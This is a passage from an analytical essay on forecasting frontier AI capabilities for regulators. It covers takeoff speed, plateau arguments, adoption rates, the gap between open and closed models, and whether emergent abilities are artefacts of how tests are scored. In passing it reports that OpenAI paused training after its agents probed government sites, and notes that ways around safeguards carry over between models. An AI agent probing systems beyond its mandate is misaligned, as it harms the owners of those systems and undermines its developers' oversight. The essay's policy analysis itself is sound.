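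In a 2021 reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a worse version will come first, but says that it may come only hours or days earlier and may achieve almost nothing. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a reactor that very nearly could. Whether a reactor can sustain one depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Over 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to about a 22,000th of its size if the factor is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can improve itself could cross a similar threshold.

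His other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our biological machinery but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. He concludes that a small change in the design of a mind can make it far more widely capable. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science or build a civilisation. AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise more evenly.

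Yudkowsky's two examples challenge different claims. The reactor shows how a smooth change in one quantity can have an abrupt effect over time, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's assumption. The comparison with chimpanzees is a more direct challenge, because it suggests that a small input could produce a large, general gain. Christiano's reply gives a good reason not to expect the same pattern in commercial AI. His reply is weaker for abilities that developers aren't trying to produce, because there AI would more closely resemble his account of evolution.

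*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that in 2022 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at over 16 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal-level result. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had the same time limits as human contestants and no tools or internet. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google DeepMind announced its own success the following Monday. Christiano accepted that he had lost the bet.

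Yudkowsky had given this result about twice the probability Christiano had, so it favours him by about two to one. This is weak evidence about takeoff, partly because both men thought gold unlikely and neither had studied the question closely. It does show that believing in smooth trends isn't enough to forecast well. Christiano had said in 2021 that automated proof was at too early a stage for him to extrapolate a trend that far.

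### Where the assumption is weakest

Google DeepMind's researchers consider threshold effects the most plausible reason to expect a jump in capabilities. For instance, a model might gain many abilities at once when its reasoning becomes coherent enough. They point out that step-by-step reasoning helps only models above a certain size, but that average performance with it improves smoothly beyond that size. They argue that other technologies have thresholds too, but large jumps are rare. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by critics of AGI forecasts, goes further and denies that any capability threshold will have particular significance.

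The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how a threshold can cause a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none counted towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks an observer who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump made by intercontinental missiles. This supports the continuity view, provided people are watching the right trends. An authority watching only the Atlantic record would have had no warning of either jump.

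AI Impacts also replies that if passing a threshold would bring a large benefit, people will spend more to reach it sooner, and the extra cost will offset much of the benefit. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they gave more explosive power per dollar. This argument works for economic value, but a regulator worried about destructive power would still have to deal with the jump.

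A new training method could also break the trend. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that evidence from past technologies might not apply after a fundamental change, and that they would then have to rethink their whole approach to safety. Even a less radical method could follow its own scaling curve and start well above the old one. They consider this unlikely but don't rule it out.

Judging by past trends, such a jump could make old forecasts wrong for years. Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who corrected for the jump but kept the old rate would soon have been far off again. Grace describes the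 pattern as a quick observation that needs further checking, but it is a good reason to re-estimate the whole trend after a large surprise.

New elicitation methods pose a more immediate problem. Many academic studies of scaling vary only the size of the model and keep the prompts and tools the same, which isolates the effect of size but may hide jumps that come from using the same model better. A developer can choose when to introduce a method it discovers itself. But if outsiders discover one that works through ordinary access to models already on the market, many users may gain an ability that no safety test has covered. Training compute would not have changed, and the research might have taken one person an afternoon. Google DeepMind's researchers call this potentially destabilising. It could be consistent with all the usual expectations about scaling and still leave an authority no time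 to prepare.

### Automated research and calendar time

The most serious difficulty for regulators arises even if the assumption is correct. Once AI systems do much of the research on AI, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Google DeepMind's researchers illustrate this with a simplified model in which *A* is the quality of AI software and *c* is a fixed amount of computing hardware. Research effort is then *cA*, and

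d*A*/d*t* = θ*c*^λ *A*^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Here θ is a constant, λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research, and β describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating, with ever shorter doubling times, if λ/β is greater than 1.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen for easy arithmetic, each doubling of quality takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the sixth takes about two, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into less than three and a half years. But quality still rises smoothly when measured against total research effort so far, in proportion to the square of that effort.

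Nobody knows whether real research would behave like this. For computer chess, where the data are best, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated λ/β at 0.83. If λ equals 1, each doubling would then take about 15 per cent longer than the last. Their median estimates for several other areas, including computer vision, were above 1, but the differences from 1 were not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could slow progress, and hardware growth, which could speed it up.

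Progress could also be very fast without unlimited acceleration. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The article compares this growth to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but steep.

Smoothness in inputs is still useful to a regulator, who can schedule tests by computation and research effort instead of the calendar, and test again each time either has doubled. If the continuity view is right, models are unlikely to change radically between two tests. But the regulator must be able to measure the inputs. Outsiders can count chips and data centres to some extent, but they would need a company to tell them how much research its AI systems are doing internally.

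The authority also needs time to act on what it finds. If changing a rule takes a year and inputs triple every year, its forecasts have to hold over a threefold increase in inputs. If inputs grow a hundredfold in that year instead, the forecasts have to hold over that whole range, and a small error in the slope leads to a large error in the forecast. Existing rules would then need wider safety margins, or the authority would have to work faster.

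Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that a sudden acceleration would look less abrupt when measured against the amount of thinking that goes into preparing for it, because AI systems would also do much of that thinking. This might be true inside an AI company, but an authority that has no such systems, or that must by law consult people before changing a rule, would still work at its old speed.

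## The case for a stable state

An authority that works at its old speed would cope much better if frontier models stopped improving, or if each improvement mattered less to it. People who expect either outcome make three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Capabilities may level off because developers run out of data, power, money or ideas. Capabilities may keep rising while their effects on the world change slowly. Or developers may build models so similar that knowledge of one applies to the rest.

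### Doubts about the method

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and chairs the start-up AMI Labs, is a leading critic of large language models (LLMs), the basis of today's frontier models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's hope that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He argues that AI systems can't plan safely without predicting the effects of their actions on the world, which almost none can do. AMI Labs is working on "world models", which predict how an imagined action would change a given state of the world.

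LeCun also supports his view with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he says is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or 115 terabytes in all. Because a small child has taken in as much data by sight as the largest models have from text, LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

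The comparison is weaker than it seems. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn. Developers also increasingly train on audio and video as well as text, and on synthetic data for tasks whose answers are easy to check, as *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), points out.

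LeCun's claim is also about what LLMs can eventually do, which leaves open how long they will keep improving. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he considers them superhuman at translation and some coding. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he cited the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars as evidence that AI systems can't deal with the physical world. Figures collected by Hobbs and colleagues partly support him. The length of drive that a car can complete without human help was doubling every 20 months, while the length of software tasks that a model can complete was doubling every seven months. But LLMs could keep getting better at hacking every year even if they remained useless for housework.

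### Diminishing returns

Toby Ord's doubts are mainly about the amount of computing power needed. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he says that each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If error is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is training compute, then α is only about 0.05. Hobbs and colleagues find that the training compute of frontier models has grown a little more than fourfold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about ten years.

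But a small fall in error can bring a large gain in ability. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by only 23 per cent between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to answer open problems in mathematics. Ord's figure shows that progress takes a lot of resources, but not when useful abilities will stop appearing.

His more specific argument concerns reasoning models, which gave developers two new uses for computing power: reinforcement learning and inference, the computation a model does while answering. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking. Developers can't keep increasing thinking time at the same pace because chip production grows too slowly, and reinforcement learning may not make up the difference. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises Ord's estimate that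 ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as three times as much inference. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times the reinforcement learning to match a hundredfold increase in inference.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Ord's argument therefore does more to explain why the newest abilities are so expensive than to predict how long they will stay that way.

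In February 2026, on *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026. Pachocki says OpenAI's pretraining curve steepened that year instead, but nobody can yet check the forecast for 2027 and later. Ord also warned that reinforcement learning works only for abilities that companies care enough about to train and whose results a computer can verify. If he is right, benchmark scores could keep climbing after progress on other abilities has slowed.

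### Two official scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues describe four possible courses for AI up to 2030, two of which would give regulators some relief. They don't assign probabilities to the four.

In "Progress Stalls", models in 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The paper compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at about 500 knots. It assumes that METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, doubles once more to about four hours and then stops growing.

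In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last. The first takes seven months, the next about nine, then twelve, fifteen and twenty. Models would go through between four and five doublings by mid-2030, compared with eight at the old pace, and would reach software tasks of about 48 hours. An authority would have more time between major advances, but it would still face far more capable models in 2030 than in 2025.

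Several things could cause a slowdown:

- **Power.** Hobbs and colleagues report estimates that training runs can keep growing at the present rate until about 2030, when electricity becomes the first constraint. A run might then draw 6 gigawatts, against about 20 for all American data centres at the time of the estimate.
- **Data.** Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which developers might use up between 2026 and 2032. Training sets have grown 2.6-fold a year, so a developer that starts with 30 trillion tokens would need all of it in less than two and a half years.
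- **Money.** The cost of computation for a frontier training run has risen 2.8-fold a year. If that continued, a run that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost about $17 billion in 2030, and investors might refuse to pay for it.
- **Ideas.** Reasoning training may fail to help much outside mathematics and coding, and researchers may find no new method as useful as the transformer.

Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons to doubt a complete stall. Researchers will probably find some better algorithms by 2030, and larger models should bring some improvement even if the returns are disappointing.

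The OECD scenarios drew on discussions with the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and others. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) says the survey found rapid but uneven progress, with models that excel at difficult work but still fail at some kinds of counting and spatial reasoning. He concludes from the OECD scenarios that governments shouldn't rely on any one forecast. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also includes a slowdown, called "Slow Burn", among its five scenarios. Governments are right to plan for a slowdown, but its inclusion in these documents isn't evidence that it is likely.

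### The slowdown of late 2024

In late 2024, many people in the industry expected a plateau, as larger pretraining runs seemed to bring smaller gains. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, as saying "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery". Many observers concluded that longer thinking would replace larger models as a source of progress, a conclusion the essay called premature.

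The disappointment had some basis. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5, released in 2025, as its largest model and charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Hobbs and colleagues report that users of LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, didn't prefer GPT-4.5 to an updated GPT-4o, although GPT-4.5 did better on a range of benchmarks.

But reasoning training had already begun to produce large gains with OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. In a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o scored 42 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 99.6. GPT-4o could complete 80 per cent of coding tasks that take a person two minutes, and GPT-5 could complete the same share of tasks that take 26 minutes. Pretraining hadn't stopped producing gains either, if Pachocki's account of 2026 is right.

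The people who predicted a plateau in 2024 were right that one way of spending money on AI had a problem, but they wrongly assumed that developers had no other. Later predictions have gone wrong too. In the plateau scenario of *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and American investment stalls. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release and that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

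The OECD's stall scenario also looks wrong so far. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, about as much as METR's tasks can reliably measure. Sixteen hours is four times the level at which progress stops in the stall scenario, and a third of what the slowdown scenario allows for mid-2030.

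This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates for a plateau. It is weaker evidence that a plateau will never come, because continued progress depended each time on somebody finding another method in time, and nobody knows how many methods are left.

### Recognising a plateau

A plateau in ability and a saturated benchmark can both produce a flat line on a chart. In the earlier example of a benchmark with equally difficult tasks, steadily improving models scored 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent in the last three generations. If ability had stopped rising at the first of those generations, all three would have scored 88 per cent, and the curve would have flattened well below the ceiling.

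A harder test makes the difference clearer. If testers made every task four units harder, the improving models would score 12, 50 and 88 per cent, while those on a plateau would score 12 per cent each time. To be confident of a plateau, an authority would want to see flat scores on many kinds of task and from several developers that were still increasing their spending on computation and research. It would also want testers to have tried new prompts and tools.

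How long a plateau lasts would also depend on its cause. If progress stopped because investors lost confidence, it could start again when they regained it. A plateau caused by the limits of the current method would probably last longer, but it too would end if somebody found a better method.

The 2026 training pauses were a company's decisions and are not evidence of such a limit. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September the Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. During a pause like this, a company can still buy chips and develop better methods, so the first model trained afterwards may be unusually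 far ahead of the last. A regulator who mistook the pause for a plateau would be unprepared for that jump.

LeCun opposes deliberately slowing AI development. Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he rejected a call to do so from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly because he considers LLMs too limited to threaten humanity.

### Slow effects

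The second claim doesn't require capabilities to level off. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) treat AI like electricity or the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. They contrast this with the view of AI as a coming superintelligence. They think the important question is how quickly people put new abilities to use.

In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates several stages in the development and adoption of AI. Researchers develop a method, such as the LLM. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people adopt these early, perhaps to make simple apps, and later everyone else changes how they work. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products and says testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

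AI companies control the speed of the first stage, but the later stages depend on everybody else. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to buy a product, try it out, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Xavier cites research on public administration finding that government agencies benefit from AI only after they change their routines, structure and culture. If a new ability takes years to spread, a regulator can study the first hospitals to use it and write rules before most of the others start.

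Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that readers won over by the disappointment might not have understood the thesis. If a weak release doesn't confirm the thesis, the strong models of 2026 don't refute it either. This makes the claim harder to overturn than a forecast of a plateau, but also harder to test, and the guide addresses the charge that the worldview is "almost tautological".

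*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, since its effects might be gradual only at first. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation, so a legislature couldn't use it as a reason to delay those laws.

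The pace of adoption also varies widely between fields. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) credits coding and agentic tasks with taking Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A programmer can install a tool in minutes and run the code to see whether it works, so regulators will have less time to respond in software than in medicine.

The danger from deliberate misuse depends on how soon the first attacker succeeds, rather than on how long attackers take on average. If a hundred criminal groups each needed five years on average to exploit a new ability, with the same chance of succeeding every week, the first would succeed after about 18 days on average. A cybersecurity agency has to be ready for that first group, whereas a labour ministry can plan around the average. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have reasoned this way when they restricted their best hacking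 models. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument for patience about AI in hospitals and offices, but a poor one for patience about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Similar models

The third claim is about differences between developers. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

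According to French Tech Journal, LeCun says that companies' models resemble one another because AI companies poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying something different. He means this as a criticism, but the similarity would help regulators. If companies build similar networks and train them in similar ways, testers can use much the same evaluations on all the models, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards is worth trying on the others.

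The lag also gives authorities some warning. If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January, they can expect an open model to have it around May and prepare for anyone to be able to use it. This works even if the frontier moves quickly, as long as open models keep following it. For instance, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after o1-preview. Testers who had learned from o1-preview how strongly thinking time affects scores could apply that to DeepSeek-R1 immediately.

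Epoch AI's figures show developers keeping pace with one another more than converging. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months and 7 points, so the gap has widened slightly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference might come from outside companies running the open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Cloutier and colleagues are more impressed by the newest open models and say GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

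Two models with the same overall score can still differ in their most dangerous skills, so an authority would have to test both before treating them as alike. Knowledge about safeguards carries over from one model to another less well than knowledge about abilities. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests or close accounts, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the model.

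Similarity also does not slow the frontier, and it could make a reset worse. Reasoning training spread from OpenAI to DeepSeek in four months, so testers had to change their methods for both companies' models at nearly the same time. If LeCun's world models succeed and other companies copy them, much of what regulators have learned about LLMs could go out of date for every developer at once.

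## Whether sudden jumps are real or produced by the measure

The reset view relies on abilities that seem to arrive suddenly. But an ability that improved gradually can also look sudden if testers gave no credit for partial success. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the best-known jumps are real or produced by the scoring, and the answer affects how much warning a regulator can expect.

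### The first list of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases from earlier research in which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They plotted performance on eight tasks against training compute for five model families: GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Four tasks, taken from the BIG-Bench collection of over 200 benchmarks, were arithmetic, transliterating phonetic symbols, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The other four tested truthfulness, the use of concepts such as compass directions in a small grid world, general knowledge (MMLU), and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context).

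The jumps came at different points in different model families. GPT-3 began to do the arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, while LaMDA needed about 10²³. Some methods of improving models also worked only above a certain size. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only those about ten times larger.

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how easily people can misread a lack of improvement with scale. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

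Wei and colleagues also saw that scoring could exaggerate a jump, because a model gets no credit for a nearly right answer if testers accept only a perfect one. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured how much probability models gave to the correct answer, and found that small models were improving even while their scores stayed close to chance. They considered this at best a partial explanation, because they couldn't use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Jumps also occurred on tasks where a model only had to choose between options.

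### Marking the same answers differently

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules explained most of the reported jumps. Their argument starts from a simple model. Suppose that a network with *N* parameters gets each token right with probability

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so that *p* rises smoothly towards 1 as the network grows. If an answer has *L* tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*^*L*, while the expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). The first quantity stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. The second falls in direct proportion to the error rate.

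"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the measure produces sudden jumps. It used four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only perfect answers counted, performance jumped as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. Since the answers hadn't changed, the scoring must have produced the difference.

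They also generated more test questions. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred sums, so it looks unable to add. With enough questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They scored each family's results by dividing their range by the typical step from one model size to the next. Results of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent have a range of 40 and a typical step of 10, which gives a score of 4. Results of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50 per cent have a range of 49 and a typical step of 1, which gives a score of 49. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules produced signs of a jump.

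In a list that researchers had compiled by hand, jumps similarly appeared under only four scoring rules. Two of these accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases: exact match, which accepts only a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade, which gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and no marks otherwise. That share may partly reflect how many tasks use these two rules, so the rescored GPT-3 answers are better evidence.

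LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and then 0.55, the multiple-choice grade stays at 0 and then jumps to 1, while the Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.30 and then 0.20.

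Schaeffer and colleagues could also create jumps where nobody had reported any, by applying similarly harsh scoring rules to networks that process images. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, drew a broad conclusion from the work, announcing that artificial general intelligence would be foreseeable. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, his 2023 reply to critics, Wei maintained that emergence isn't easy to predict from smaller models. He added that nobody knows the full range of abilities that have emerged, because nobody has tested every possible task. Better scoring rules don't remove this limitation, since they can only be applied to tasks that someone has tested.

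### Ten tokens and a hundred steps

The same arithmetic applies to work with many steps, such as the hundred-step job described earlier. The table shows the chance of getting every token or step right, assuming that all are equally hard and that errors are independent.

| Accuracy per token or step | Expected errors in ten | All ten right | All hundred right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 11% | Almost 0 |
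| 90% | 1 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each token or step right 95 per cent of the time will usually get a ten-token answer right but will almost never finish a hundred-step job. This explains why success on long tasks comes late, but the rise need not be sudden. The success rate on a hundred-step job goes from 10 to 80 per cent as accuracy per step goes from 97.7 to 99.8 per cent, a tenfold drop in errors. If each generation of models halved the error rate, successive generations might finish 2, 13, 37, 61 and 78 per cent of the jobs. That rise is steep but gradual, though it would look like a jump to testers who skipped the middle three generations.

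Real errors are rarely independent. A model that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better than the table suggests. But if a model cannot do one of the hundred steps, it will never finish, however good it is at the rest, and it may start succeeding abruptly once it learns that step.

### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

People can't always extrapolate a smooth curve. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), three of whom had worked on the 2023 experiments, showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of openly available models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced the calculations that turn a model's output into a score on each question.

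Scoring starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this number rose with training compute, and the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. The testing software then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

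Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives all 0.6 to one of them. For any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude, and averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out this variation.

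The Brier score didn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the incorrect answer choices. The earlier result is therefore of limited use to regulators. Changing the scoring rule removed LaMDA's jumps from a graph of existing results, but it would not necessarily have let researchers predict the results of a model that nobody had trained yet. The 2024 experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, but larger models have the same problem because it comes from how testers calculate scores.

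### Hundreds of training runs

Most studies of scaling train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seeds. A seed determines the random parts of training, such as a network's starting values and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, 200 networks of each size learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into those that had learned a method that still worked on the longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could have seen either a jump or a steady rise, depending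 on the random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the scoring method had created the two groups. They replaced exact match with the network's largest error on any single token, which changes continuously, and the two groups were still there. So the difference between two networks could be real and sharp even though the chance of success was changing slowly.

The two groups did appear abruptly, as soon as the networks had three layers, or two attention heads (parallel units within a layer) when depth was fixed. The researchers interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so a researcher with just one network of each size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

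The researchers then tested language models. Training a large model hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they took two small ones from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced part of each network with random values and trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, most versions of the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, one group still scored near zero, while another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 versions did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, already did so when MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data.

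The two groups also appeared in a continuous measure of error. In a statistical test, the chance of a single group producing a pattern that clear was less than one in a thousand. A separate experiment on English grammar had a similar result. Most of the six-layer networks trained to turn statements into questions got every question in the final test right, but some got every one wrong.

These results suggest that a better measure will not always turn a jump into a smooth curve, and that a forecast should give the probability that a model will have an ability. If five developers each trained a model with an independent 30 per cent chance of acquiring a dangerous skill, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one model had it. An authority that tested one company's model would learn little about the other four.

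It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models, because the networks were tiny by comparison and the MMLU result partly reflected learning an answer format. Developers are unlikely to test it by training a flagship model 80 times. But the small networks' ordinary training errors formed only one group, so a smooth fall in overall error would not have revealed which networks had learned the skill.

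### Emergence without a jump

Both sides of the debate use "emergence" to mean a sudden rise in scores. Scientists who study complex systems usually use the word differently, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains. They call a property emergent if it allows a new and much simpler description of the system that still predicts its behavior, whether or not anything changes abruptly. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and volume without tracking any molecules.

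On this definition, a jump in accuracy is not enough to show emergence. Researchers would also have to look inside the model and find that it had organised what it learned in a new, more economical way. The grokking network described earlier is a good candidate because it replaced memorised sums with a general method. It had built most of that method before its score jumped.

The distinction matters when an authority decides how widely to test. A model that has memorised answers to chemistry questions may fail if the details change, while one that has formed a general method may also solve problems that no tester has tried. Both could have the same benchmark score and the same earlier scores. Krakauer and colleagues think that language models have at best shown emergent capabilities. In their view, nobody has yet shown emergent intelligence, by which they mean using a few economical descriptions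 to solve a broad range of problems.

### Jumps from guessing to 90 per cent

The most worrying kind of jump would take a model from guessing to reliable success in one step of scaling. Google DeepMind researchers assessing approximate continuity searched the literature for such cases. On most tasks with reported emergence, scores rose by no more than 50 percentage points. The researchers found only a few jumps from chance to above 90 per cent and described two. One was GPT-3's on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, and the other was GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than by its known outcome.

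Hindsight Neglect was an unusual task, because it came from a competition for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In both cases, the models compared also differed widely in training compute. The jump on MAWPS came with a more than tenfold increase. The increase for GPT-4 was about tenfold, though this is an outside estimate because the true figures are unknown. If OpenAI had trained three more models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with about 1.8 times the compute of the last, testers might have seen the ability rise in stages, or they might have found that it really did appear all at once.

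Successive frontier models are now usually closer together in training compute. Hobbs and colleagues found that this compute grew a little over fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months, and developers release several models in that time. Very large jumps between one model and the next should therefore be less common, unless they come from a new training method.

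However, 90 per cent reliability is a high threshold for calling a model dangerous. It suits the complex plans that worry Google DeepMind's researchers most, but a criminal who can easily try again doesn't need such a reliable model. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 independent attempts have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A jump from 0 to 10 per cent could therefore matter a great deal, even though it would hardly show on many graphs.

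### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs an exercise that shows how much the choice of measure matters. In "The Last Ones", a model has to break into a company's simulated network and steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as grouped into nine milestones.

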